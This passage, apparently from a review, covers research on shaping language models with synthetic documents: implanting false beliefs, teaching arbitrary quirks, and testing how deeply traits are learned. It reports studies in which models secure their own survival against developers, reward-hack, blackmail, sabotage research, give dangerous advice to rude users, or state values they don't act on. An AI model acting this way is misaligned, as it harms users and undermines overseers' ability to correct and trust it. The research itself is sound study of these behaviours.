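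The number of documents also matters, up to a point. Models typically began to adopt false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts required more. The otter example's several thousand documents fall within that range, but the two studies that aimed to change behaviour, one on reward hacking and one on the section sign, used far more text. Repeating a smaller corpus several times worked well for facts the model already treated as plausible. An invented assistant's arbitrary habit doesn't contradict anything the model has already learned, so it may be relatively easy to teach.

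Slocum and colleagues also mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text and put a tag before each synthetic document. Without these measures, their models tended to bring up the new fact when asked unrelated questions. Donnelly and colleagues left the tag out because they wanted the section sign to appear in many settings. Leaving it out can make a marker less informative to a developer, since a model that mentions otters everywhere may do so only because too much of its training data was about otters.

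### Stories about virtuous beings

Character documents can be dense and direct, or they can be stories that introduce the character gradually. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested both as part of a larger study of whether writing about AI affects how AI behaves. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed only the text about AI systems. In two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents portraying AIs in high-stakes situations choosing either well or badly. The researchers then gave each model a scenario, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between two actions. The table shows how often it chose the misaligned one, such as securing its own survival against its developers' wishes.

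| Training text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more informative. For each scenario in the other column, the corpus contained nearly 3,000 documents about an AI choosing well in a similar situation, so a good score there could come from something close to memorising the answers. The improvement carried over to scenarios with no such documents, but the small effect of the documents about badly behaved AIs did not. Post-training reduced the gap between the models but did not close it. Even when prompted to behave well, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for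 the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The test is a simple choice between two written options, so it measures what a model picks more than what it would do.

For the stories, Tice and colleagues used a being with no history, named with a special symbol that had no prior meaning. In 28,872 long stories set in many places and periods, it behaved according to a list of constitutional principles. After training, the researchers told the model that it was one of these beings and gave it the same scenarios. It chose the misaligned action less often than a model trained on ordinary web text did. That comparison overstates the stories' effect, because the researchers had also removed most discussion of AI from this model's training text, and the table shows that this removal alone lowers the rate.

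The dense documents worked much better than the stories, and better than a set of classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Tice and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The dense documents resemble short articles and focus almost entirely on what the AI does and why, while a story spends most of its words on plot, scenery and other people. The documents also dealt with the same high-stakes situations as the test, and a small model may be unable to generalise from kindness in a village to a decision about its own shutdown. Separating these explanations would require dense documents about the same symbol. The researchers call their result preliminary.

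The best corpus for a marker is probably a wide variety of documents that each make the quirk plain, rather than text that states it as often and as baldly as possible. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their documents with plain expository text of the same length about the same false fact, the result was worse. *Story Imprinting* also reports that 6,000 stories about human characters were enough to change the Assistant.

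### Knowing the character and being it

Berglund and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy to explain what a model might lack. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He now knows a fact about Brad Pitt, but he won't go looking for the pills until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

In most of the results above, the model has read about a character and is then prompted to play it. When the prompt names Pangolin, for example, the model answers as Pangolin would. Similarly, the researchers had to tell the model that it was the being in the stories. These results are good evidence that documents can teach a model to play a character it has never seen demonstrated, but weak evidence for premise 2, because the prompt already specifies who is speaking. The study of reward hacking comes closer to supporting that premise,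 because the documents were about Claude and the models changed their own conduct without anyone telling them in the test to act like the Claude in the documents.

Some developers try to build in the connection. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* takes ordinary pretraining documents and inserts short first-person reflections, written as the intended persona commenting on what it has just read. Each reflection follows the special symbol that will later introduce the assistant's turn in a chat. Post-training then only has to attach the Assistant to a persona that already exists, a step the paper calls persona binding.

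In the otter example, a developer can check the connection by asking the model for help with the tap and having it answer in its own voice, as the assistant from the documents, and as a gruff plumber in a short story. If Premise 2 is true, otters should appear in the first two answers but not in the plumber's. Otters in only the second answer, or in all three, would count against the premise. Even the predicted pattern would leave some doubt, because the model might give the Assistant a habit it learned from someone who merely resembles the Assistant.

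## Which character the model took the quirk from

A corpus about one character usually includes others. The otter documents also feature a satisfied customer and an engineer, among others, and a model might pick up a habit from any of them. If the model then mentions otters while giving advice about a dripping tap, the developer would want to know which character the habit came from. *Story Imprinting* is the fullest attempt so far to find out. It gave different quirks to different kinds of human character, trained a model on all the stories together, and checked which quirk appeared in ordinary chat.

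### From dialogue to story to chat

A language model writes each story in two steps. It first writes a dialogue in which one person asks another for help, then, given a separate prompt, adds third-person narration around the lines. This lets the researchers change the narration without changing any of the spoken words. The finished story, usually 500 to 1,000 words long, becomes the Assistant's reply in a chat example where the user asks for a story about two named people and doesn't mention any quirk.

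In one story, two people in a test kitchen are working out how long a lemon-tahini bowl will keep in the fridge. Oona tells Selcuk he must not use a contaminated dataset. He agrees, then says that American crows choose which food to hide partly by how shiny the wrapper is. From then on he works a fact about crows into almost everything he says, while still answering her questions.

The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and tested it with Bloom, an automated tool in which one language model plays the user and talks to another. The simulated user asks for help with a barbecue, a bathroom floor or a new puppy, and after two turns forbids the Assistant to do something. A judge model counts the conversation only if the animal comes up in more than one reply.

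### Rival pairs and swapped markers

The researchers compared two kinds of character by mixing 4,000 stories about helpful, polite people with 4,000 about a rival type, such as dismissive people who want the conversation to end. A prohibition prompts the helpful characters to talk about bees and the dismissive ones to talk about crows. Half the stories of each type contain no prohibition and no animals.

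Suppose the trained model talks about bees more often than crows. The helpful characters may have had more influence on it, or bees may just be easier to learn. The researchers therefore built a second dataset with the animals swapped and trained separate models on it. These invented figures show why the swap is needed:

| Training data (all figures invented) | Helpful characters' animal | Dismissive characters' animal | Difference |
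|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful: bees; dismissive: crows | 60% | 10% | +50 |
| Helpful: crows; dismissive: bees | 30% | 40% | −10 |
| Average | 45% | 25% | +20 |

In this example, the helpful characters have more influence than the dismissive ones, but the choice of animal makes a bigger difference than the choice of character. If *c* is the advantage of being the helpful characters' animal and *a* is the advantage of being a bee, the top row gives *c* + *a* = 50 and the next gives *c* − *a* = −10, so *c* = 20 and *a* = 30. Someone who saw only the top row would think the helpful characters had six times the influence of the dismissive ones, while someone who saw only the next row would think they had slightly less.

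In the real experiment with Kimi-K2.6, the Assistant took up the helpful characters' animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' animal in about 10%, averaged over both assignments. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that the Assistant takes more from characters who resemble it. They also found the effect when the helpful character's rival was sarcastic but gave good advice, sounded expert while giving harmful instructions, was a peer who asked as many questions as he answered, or was the person seeking help. The gap was smallest with the help-seeker, whose animal the Assistant took up about 20% of the time, compared with about 30% for the helper's.

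The effect also appeared when the trigger was rudeness and the quirks were talking like a pirate and talking like Shakespeare. GPT-4.1 showed the quirks less often than Kimi but also favoured the helpful characters.

### Calling up the rival

The models had also learned the dismissive characters' animal, though it seldom appeared in ordinary chat. The researchers gave the trained models a system prompt describing an assistant who is checked out, resents being asked and wants the exchange to end. Models that had talked about bees switched to crows, or the other way round in the swapped version. A one-line prompt asking for a sarcastic, eye-rolling style similarly brought out the sarcastic characters' animal. Prompts for the saboteur and the peer had weaker effects and mostly just suppressed the helpful characters' animal.

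The prompt doesn't have to match a character exactly. The dismissive prompt also brought out the rival animal in models whose training stories had contained sarcastic characters but no dismissive ones. A curt, bored assistant is evidently more like a sarcastic helper than a friendly one.

In another experiment, the rival was a helpful person with three peculiarities: sarcasm, a numbered list in every reply, and a closing sentence in French. The researchers varied the resemblance to the rival by using system prompts to add these features one at a time. With no system prompt, the ordinary helper's animal was more common. With two of the three features, the rival's animal was more common, whether the researchers had started with the sarcasm or the French. With all three, the ordinary helper's animal had almost disappeared.

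All these models had been through post-training, but the effect doesn't seem to need a ready-made Assistant. The researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the stories as plain text and then introduced a persona through sample dialogues in the prompt. When the persona was a helpful AI assistant, it adopted the helpful characters' animal more often than any other characters' animal. The researchers also tried a persona called Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. Fred tended to adopt the dismissive and sarcastic characters' animals, although he still adopted the helper's more often than the peer's or the help-seeker's.

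The base-model result weakened substantially when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling pretraining data. Simpler triggered habits, which nothing in the data competed with, persisted when mixed with ordinary chat examples. Developers who put character documents into midtraining always mix them with other text, so the clear separation between characters in these experiments is probably close to the best case.

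### The Yale sweatshirt

Swapping the animals controls only for the effect of the animals themselves. Dismissive characters also speak in shorter sentences than helpful ones, give less advice and appear in less cheerful scenes, and any of these differences could affect what a model learns. *Story Imprinting* acknowledges this problem, and one of its experiments largely avoids it by making the two kinds of character identical except for a name.

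In these stories, the helper owns a mug, a sweatshirt or a diploma from a university that plays no part in the conversation. When the other person says they are confused, the helper starts bringing up otters or octopuses. A program filled in the name of either an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less selective one, such as Wichita State. The two swapped datasets contained the same 7,216 stories and differed only in the university names.

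GPT-4.1 adopted the animal used by helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' animal in 21.7%. An ordinary chat about a puppy contains no information about where the Assistant went to university. Deference to a prestigious source also does little to explain the difference, because a comparison to an otter contains no claim to defer to. The researchers conclude that the model represents the Assistant as more like someone from an elite university. This might be a by-product of the Assistant's skill in technical subjects, or post-training might have favored such a character because it was useful for giving good answers. When asked where it would have studied, ChatGPT often names MIT.

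The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. GPT-4.1 favoured the elite characters in all six combinations of animals and prose style tested, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. Adding more narration widened the gap for otters and octopuses and nearly closed it for dolphins and elephants. Kimi showed a large gap under two training settings (44.7% against 13.0% in one) and no clear gap under a third, which used a higher learning rate. The main comparison of helpful and dismissive characters on Kimi used the same higher rate, and the difference was still large. Affinity therefore seems to depend much more reliably on how a character behaves than on what sweatshirt the character wears.

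### Preferences, harm and moral priorities

Quirks about bees and otters are easy to trace to a character, but developers care more about traits with consequences. *Story Imprinting* includes three such traits, which need more careful controls than the animal quirks.

One is a liking for certain work. The helper in these stories gives good advice about spreadsheets and good comfort to people in trouble, and never states a preference. Only the narration differs. In one version, the helper's fingers rest on the keyboard like a pianist's when somebody mentions merging two sheets, and in another they stop mid-keystroke. Two judge models removed any story whose narration named a preference outright. The researchers then asked Kimi, in so many words, which of two tasks it would rather do:

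| Training stories | Chose the spreadsheet task over emotional support | Chose a logic task over finding comforting books or films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Narration neutral about both tasks | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Uptake of the liking, measured against the neutral stories, is 0.40 on the scale from 0 to 1. The liking also spread to logic puzzles, which the stories never mention, but the dislike barely did. Stories about Latin and botany gave similar results. Even the neutral stories pushed GPT-4.1 substantially away from spreadsheets, and the researchers did not investigate why.

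The second trait is harmful. A helper gives sound advice until the other person insults him, then stays friendly but starts giving subtly dangerous advice. After training on 6,000 stories, 100 of which (1.7%) showed this trait, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who turned rude, and in none with a user who stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The test topics, which included insulin doses and a tripping circuit breaker, were unlike anything in the stories.

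Some of that 16% may reflect a different fault. A model that retracts a safety warning because the user is angry could be giving in rather than taking revenge, so the researchers wrote a stricter test. A user mentions early on that naproxen once gave them hives and wheezing. Later they insult the Assistant's prose style, which has nothing to do with medicine, and ask whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, a relative of naproxen. GPT-4.1 trained on the 100 harmful stories almost never chose the dangerous option in such tests. After 2,000 stories, it chose that option 8.4–64.4% of the time, depending on the question. Stories can clearly teach the habit, but the evidence that 100 are enough is weaker than the 16% figure implies, at least for GPT-4.1. Kimi chose dangerous options in 3.2–21.5% of cases after 100 stories, although its control model also had some trouble with the ibuprofen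 question.

The third trait is the moral belief about future generations and people alive today. Besides the choice between charities, the researchers put open questions to GPT-4.1, and they also trained it on a version of the stories with the universities swapped:

| Training stories | Open answers favouring the future | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
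| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters argue for the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters argue for the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

On the charity test, where the control model had already shifted, most of the elite characters' effect appears as a fall in future-focused choices when they argued for the present. In the open answers, it appears mostly as a rise when they argued for the future. Comparing the two swapped datasets directly avoids the shifted control baseline and gives a gap of 33.7 points on the open questions and 27.0 on the charities. Kimi's gaps were smaller, at 22.4 and 13.3. The Kimi model whose elite characters argued for the present still chose the future-focused charity more often than the control did (68.5% against 63.4%), which agreement with those characters can't explain.

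### Copying or resemblance

The researchers give four reasons to doubt that the model has only learned to pair "don't" with an animal. Insults and harmful advice take different words every time, so there is no phrase to copy. The spreadsheet stories contain no statement of preference, yet the Assistant states one. A rule linking "don't" to an animal would not make the model favour the helpful character's animal over the dismissive character's. The habit also appears when the prohibition is in the user's first message, although in the stories the prohibition always comes later.

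The replies about insults and spreadsheets are convincing for those traits, but they don't show that bees came to appear in the chats in the same way. The last reply is modest support, because the rates were lower when the prohibition came first and averaged under 10% for every pair in the base model.

The comparison of rivals bears most directly on the bees, but a determined sceptic can explain part of it as surface copying. The rule might be that "don't" leads to bees when the preceding text is courteous and informative, and to crows when it is curt. That would produce bees in an ordinary chat with an assistant, and crows when a system prompt made the replies curt. It is harder to explain this way why the Assistant took less from the saboteur than from the honest helper, because the saboteur sounds exactly like a competent helper and only the content of his advice is bad. In one story,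 he urges a woman whose lease limits her to a forty-pound dog to adopt a mastiff cross and register it at thirty-nine. The woman grows suspicious and walks out, however, so the scene contains other clues. The university experiment has no such clues, which makes it the best evidence against surface copying despite its uneven size.

The researchers' explanation uses the model's internal state. Let *L*(story) be that state just after the trigger in a story, and *L*(chat) the state at the same point in a conversation. Training teaches the model to produce behaviour *B* from *L*(story). If *L*(chat) is similar enough, the model produces *B* in the conversation too. The two states must be similar despite some large differences, such as that between a narrated scene and a live chat, but how similar they are must depend on how the character has behaved so far. In preliminary experiments, quirks from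 stories about AIs did not transfer significantly better than quirks from stories about humans, so whether the character is an AI appears to matter less than how it treats people.

This account is hard to disprove because *Story Imprinting* gives no way to measure the similarity except by checking whether the quirk carried over, which is what the similarity is supposed to explain. The experiment with sarcasm, lists and French helps because the researchers set the degree of resemblance themselves, and the quirk's transfer mostly tracked it.

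An independent measure would be better, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, provide something close to one. They did not use stories. They trained two small open models on example replies that all came under one system prompt, such as a playful mentor's, and then looked for the trained behaviour under other system prompts. One of the four behaviours was as arbitrary as a marker can be: the model learned to put the word "goblin" into its answers. The procedure had three parts:

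1. Before training, they ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each system prompt and averaged its activations at the last token of the input. They did the same with no system prompt, to represent the default persona, and measured the cosine distance between the averages (0 means that they point in the same direction).
2. After training, they computed how narrowly the behaviour had stayed in place, as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others.
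3. They compared the two numbers across 15 training prompts, four behaviours and both models, which makes 120 trained models.

The further a prompt's persona was from the default before training, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt afterwards. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues present the distance as a way to rank contexts, not to predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

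The researchers also tried to bring the playful mentor persona closer to the default one. They trained the model to answer under the mentor prompt as it would with no prompt, and then taught it the new behaviour. Reward hacking learned under the mentor prompt now spread freely, with the gap between that prompt and the others falling from 18.5 points to about zero. For goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Resemblance to the default persona therefore does seem to influence where a quirk appears, but moving the persona closer made only a modest difference for goblins, the one arbitrary quirk in the study.

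### A habit of helpful people

*Story Imprinting* suggests that its results complicate the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the response in each training example. Here, it would be a character who writes a story when a user requests one, which doesn't seem to be evidence that the Assistant itself talks about bees. Pretraining is also unlikely to have produced a persona, available for selection, who brings up bees whenever someone says "don't".

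The objection has force against a strict reading, on which training only shifts weight between characters that the model already knows. In terms of Bayes' rule, training would then change only P(*h*), the probability that the Assistant is a helpful character. The stories may instead change P(bees | *h*), the model's picture of what a helpful character does. In that case, the Assistant stays helpful, but the model now expects helpful people to talk about bees. The researchers say something similar, that the model learned a general association between helpful characters and the triggered habit. On this reading, the idea that the Assistant is one character among many gains some support, since the Assistant picked up a habit taught to other people, but the claim that finetuning mainly selects among existing characters is weakened.

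The Assistant could have picked up the otters as something that kind, knowledgeable people do, without the model ever having identified it with the assistant in the documents. This is a problem for a developer who relies on Premise 2, that otters in ordinary use show that the model applies the documents' character to itself. The earlier check, which asked for a gruff plumber in a short story, can't separate these possibilities, because a gruff plumber should leave out the otters in either case. A better check would also ask for a kind and patient plumber. If he compares washers to otters' paws too, the habit belongs to a type of person, and its presence in the Assistant is little evidence that the model has taken on one particular character, with the rest of that character's traits.

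A quirk's absence is just as easy to misread. A developer who trained a model on the helpful and dismissive stories but tested only the default Assistant would find the dismissive characters' animal in about one conversation in ten, and might conclude that the model had hardly learned it. Testing with one system prompt would show that it had. Zhao and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case by penalizing any change in the model's replies when there was no system prompt. Qwen3-4B then mentioned goblins in 61.0% of replies under the prompt used in training and in 4.5% under other prompts.

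The same could happen by accident if the documents portray a character unlike the current Assistant, for example a terse one when earlier training has made the Assistant warm. The model would leave otters out of its advice about the tap, and the developer might generate another hundred thousand documents to teach a habit that the model already had. It would take less work to repeat the test with a system prompt that asks for a terse assistant without mentioning otters, and to give the control model the same prompt. If only the trained model brings up otters, it has learned the habit from the documents but does not yet associate it with the Assistant that users meet.

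## How deeply the trait was learned

The otter habit may be superficial even when it clearly belongs to the Assistant that users meet. A "deep" trait can mean at least four things: the model can describe the trait, acts on it, keeps it when challenged, or retains it through later training. A model can do some of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

| Sense of depth | Test for the otters | Mistake to avoid |
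|---|---|---|
| States the trait | Ask the model whether it has any habits of speech | Asking whether it likes otters, which invites a yes |
| Acts on it | Ask about the dripping tap and count the comparisons | Counting every mention of an otter |
| Keeps it under challenge | Argue that the habit came from finetuning and isn't really the model's own, then ask about the tap | Asking the model to stop |
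| Retains it | Train the model on ordinary chats without otters, then ask about the tap again | Leaving the control model out of the extra training |

Asking the model to stop using a quirk is a poor test of how deeply it learned the quirk, because a good assistant drops any mannerism that irritates the user.

### Belief depth

The most detailed tests of depth concern facts rather than traits. Slocum and colleagues asked whether a model that repeats an implanted falsehood also believes it. They define belief depth by whether the model uses the claim in tasks where it matters only indirectly, maintains it under scrutiny, and represents it internally much as it represents real knowledge.

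The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods. The first was a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible. The second, mechanistic editing, directly altered the weights that link one concept to another. The third was synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on 40,000 documents. The facts ranged from plausible recent news to what the researchers call egregious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

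To test indirect use, researchers asked a model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F to write code for a smart oven, and asked it about safety rules in commercial kitchens. A second model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth, and skipped unclear answers. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) and prompting both worked well for most facts, while mechanistic editing worked poorly.

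Models trained by SDF mostly stuck to a false claim under scrutiny, while prompted models often abandoned it. The researchers told the model that its finetuning had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The SDF-trained models often argued back with details from their training documents. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference, although this may only mean that nobody had trained it to question its own beliefs.

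A further comparison helps to distinguish belief from acting. When the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a falsehood was true, it answered simple questions as if it believed the falsehood, but did poorly when they also told it to examine its reasoning.

For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. After SDF, the probe classified most implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But it did the same after prompting, and prompted beliefs collapsed in debate, so passing this test is weak evidence of depth. In a stricter version, they put 20 false and 20 true facts into one smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 to classify the one left out. These probes identified most of the falsehoods and missed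 only the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Even when a probe identifies a falsehood, it may be detecting something other than disbelief, since the synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web text does.

SDF was most brittle when a claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the same law, it correctly called the law false.

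The fame of the people and institutions in the documents made no difference to belief. *Story Imprinting* cites this result as another reason to doubt that deference explains the influence of the Yale sweatshirts. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious claims and had little or no effect on the others. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

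### Do the criteria work for traits?

Slocum and colleagues did not test values, which they list as a limitation. Their test of indirect use is easy to apply to traits, because a developer can look for otters or candour in tasks very different from anything in the documents.

Scrutiny is harder to apply to a quirk. Evidence can count against a claim about ovens, but it is hard to see what would count against comparing a washer to an otter's paw. A model could correctly agree that the habit came from training and still keep it. Candour can be challenged, though more by temptation than by argument, as when a user plainly wants reassurance or the model can finish a task only by hiding a mistake.

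The internal test is the hardest to adapt. Researchers could run a truth probe on the sentence "I often compare things to otters", but this would test the model's belief about itself rather than the habit. A fairer test would compare the internal basis of the otter habit with that of a habit from ordinary training, such as opening with a short answer. But habits have no obvious equivalent of true and false, so it isn't clear what the probe should detect.

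There is also some doubt about whether the criteria measure depth even for beliefs. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied a belief about reward hacking. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks sometimes start to behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent it, apparently because the cheating then no longer implies a bad character. This is called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could do the same job in advance:

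1. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws.
2. They tested the belief with questions, indirect tasks, hostile prompts and debate, mostly adapted from the tests for false facts. The trained model expressed the belief far more often than the original did, and it judged its own cheating more kindly.
3. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The model learned to cheat almost every time.
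4. They measured misconduct elsewhere, for example whether the model would frame a colleague. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

The documents had apparently made misconduct worse, while inoculation prompting kept it close to the level of models that never cheated. Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone raised the score on one test. The result held when the researchers excluded that test.

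In another case, documents did affect later learning. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a connection that the original model did not make. After the model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it gave substantially more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF, at this scale, can add a new association that lasts through further training but does not easily override an old one. They tested only one model and one training environment, and the distinction between adding and overriding is rather loose.

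If they are right, an arbitrary quirk is easier to learn than candour, which may have to displace something the model already learned, such as an expectation that assistants reassure people. The model could then learn the quirk more deeply than candour, even though it learned both from the same documents.

### Reciting a trait and showing it

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind directly observed the gap between what a model says and what it does when they trained Gemini 3 Flash towards a short list of good traits. For midtraining, they generated emails, forum threads and research papers about a Gemini that had the traits. For chat training, they had a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, invent situations where each trait would matter. The larger model answered with the trait in its system prompt, then revised the answer in a separate conversation. The researchers filtered out poor examples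 and removed the system prompt before training.

Deliberately abstract questions, such as "What are three important values?", tested recall. A judge model gave each point in the answer 0 to 2 marks for how well it matched a trait on the list. Midtraining raised recall much more than chat training alone did. But the early midtrained models, which already scored better on recall, did not reliably show the traits in conversation.

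Later versions did better, with chat training improving behaviour on all four safety tests and midtraining on most of them. The team had changed many things about the documents and did not test each change separately, so it is unclear which changes helped. They suspect that a bare list of traits was part of the problem, because it led the writer model to force traits into situations where they didn't belong. The list that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them.

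Some failures appeared only under sustained pressure. A single question can't show whether a model changes its mind whenever a user disagrees. In one test, an auditor model had five turns to make Gemini violate a trait, and before each turn it decided whether to press harder, ease off or change approach. The same kind of test would distinguish a candid assistant from a spineless one in the chat about the wrong date, because only the spineless one should agree if the user goes on to "correct" a date that was right.

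To produce their models whose stated motivation differs from the one they act on, Baines and colleagues used an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter that ranks crews by fairness and never mentions price. They then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In new cases where the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, this fell to 13%.

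In conversation, the two models were nearly indistinguishable. Both could state the charter's clauses and claimed to prefer following rules to making money. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, used it to narrow the options, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

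They also varied how much more the charter's crew cost. As the price rose, the model stuck to the charter without the 164 conflicting examples but gave it up more readily with them. A developer could measure the otter habit in a similar way, by asking for shorter and shorter replies. Mentioning an otter takes up little of a 300-word reply but much of a 20-word one, so the length at which the otters disappear roughly measures how strongly the habit competes with the user's request.

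### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

A model can also know a set of values well but attribute them to the wrong character. For example, Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The gap remained after they added chat examples in which the Assistant answered in line with the constitution, and it remained even in a finished product, Claude Opus 4.5. Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less in tests. But Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test of research sabotage when the scenario gave the AI another name, which suggests that part of its good conduct depended on the name Claude.

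In the otter example, the developer could ask the model whether it has any habits of speech, and separately ask the same question about the assistant, using the name from the documents. If otters come up only when the developer asks about the named assistant, the model has learned about the character without applying the habit to itself.

### Describing a habit nobody mentioned

Like the Gemma model that identified itself as cautious, other models can sometimes describe their own behaviour even when their training data don't describe it. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier gamble in multiple-choice questions, using data that avoided words such as "risk". When they asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "bold" 54% of the time, and most of its other answers were "aggressive" or "reckless". A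 model trained to take the safer option always answered "cautious". In another experiment, a model that had learned to manoeuvre users into saying "bark" could usually pick that word from a list of 100.

The researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness. It is better evidence than reciting a description from training, because the model must have based its description on something it learned about the behaviour. A model trained on documents about otters may only be repeating what it has read.

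Accurate self-description doesn't show that a model has learned a trait deeply. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced such self-description with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the lowest rank possible, and a single steering vector recovered nearly all of the behavioural effect. The ability is also unreliable in models without special training, according to *Introspection Adapters* (2026).

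A model may not learn the trait as something entirely about itself. The model that took risks also tended to describe a user's friend, Lucy, as risk-seeking, though less strongly. When Betley and colleagues added examples of other people choosing normally, this tendency almost disappeared, even for people who were not in those examples.

Slocum and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about models' self-reports. They told models that their recent finetuning had included something false and asked what it was. Models trained without measures to keep the new fact out of unrelated answers sometimes named the right topic. But they named it about as often when told the information was true, so the topic was probably just prominent in the model. A developer who asks a model which animal it tends to mention can check for this by also asking which animal it never mentions. If the answer is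 "otters" both times, the model's account is weak evidence of its habits.

A result from Betley and colleagues may help explain the gap between "Claude" and "you". They trained models to pursue one codeword by default and another when simulating "Quanta-Lingua", a made-up name. They asked the models who was more likely to steer a conversation towards a given codeword, with a tempting false name as the alternative. When the correct answer was Quanta-Lingua, the models gave it a 40% probability, but when it was "you", they gave it only 18%. GPT-4o without this training gave 1% in both cases. The researchers speculate that models already have firm ideas about themselves and almost none about Quanta-Lingua. For the same reason, training on new documents about Claude might change a model's answers about "you" less than its answers about "Claude".

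### Through later training

Evidence on whether traits last through later training is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic chat and agent training. The other three first trained on documents about the constitution, then on one of three kinds of chat data. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage on tests of values, misconduct and knowledge of the constitution. However, the reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

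Tice and colleagues found a benefit from training on documents about well-behaved AIs. The benefit shrank but persisted after further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Some of this further training also taught safety.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result with the same kind of documents. It compares a model midtrained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well with one midtrained on as many about AIs choosing badly. Both then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good examples still did better. On more realistic chat tests, the two usually scored about the same, and on tool-use tests, neither differed clearly from a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.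 On one benchmark, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples.

These studies used different models, documents and later training, so they don't isolate a cause. Constitutional documents explain a character and its reasons at length, while the documents in the OpenAI experiment described choices in particular scenarios. Still, traits seem to last better when later training supports them. Later training can also build traits by itself. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits directly and found gains that extended beyond the subjects covered in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

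### Common but shallow, useful but gone

A high otter count can make the trait seem more deeply learned than it is. The Google DeepMind team tried to teach Gemini when to act on its own initiative, using examples in which it asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?", because it hadn't grasped the principle behind the examples. Two models with the same uptake of otters, say *U* = 0.5, could also respond very differently to more training. After a thousand chats without otters, one might still be at 0.45 and the other at zero.

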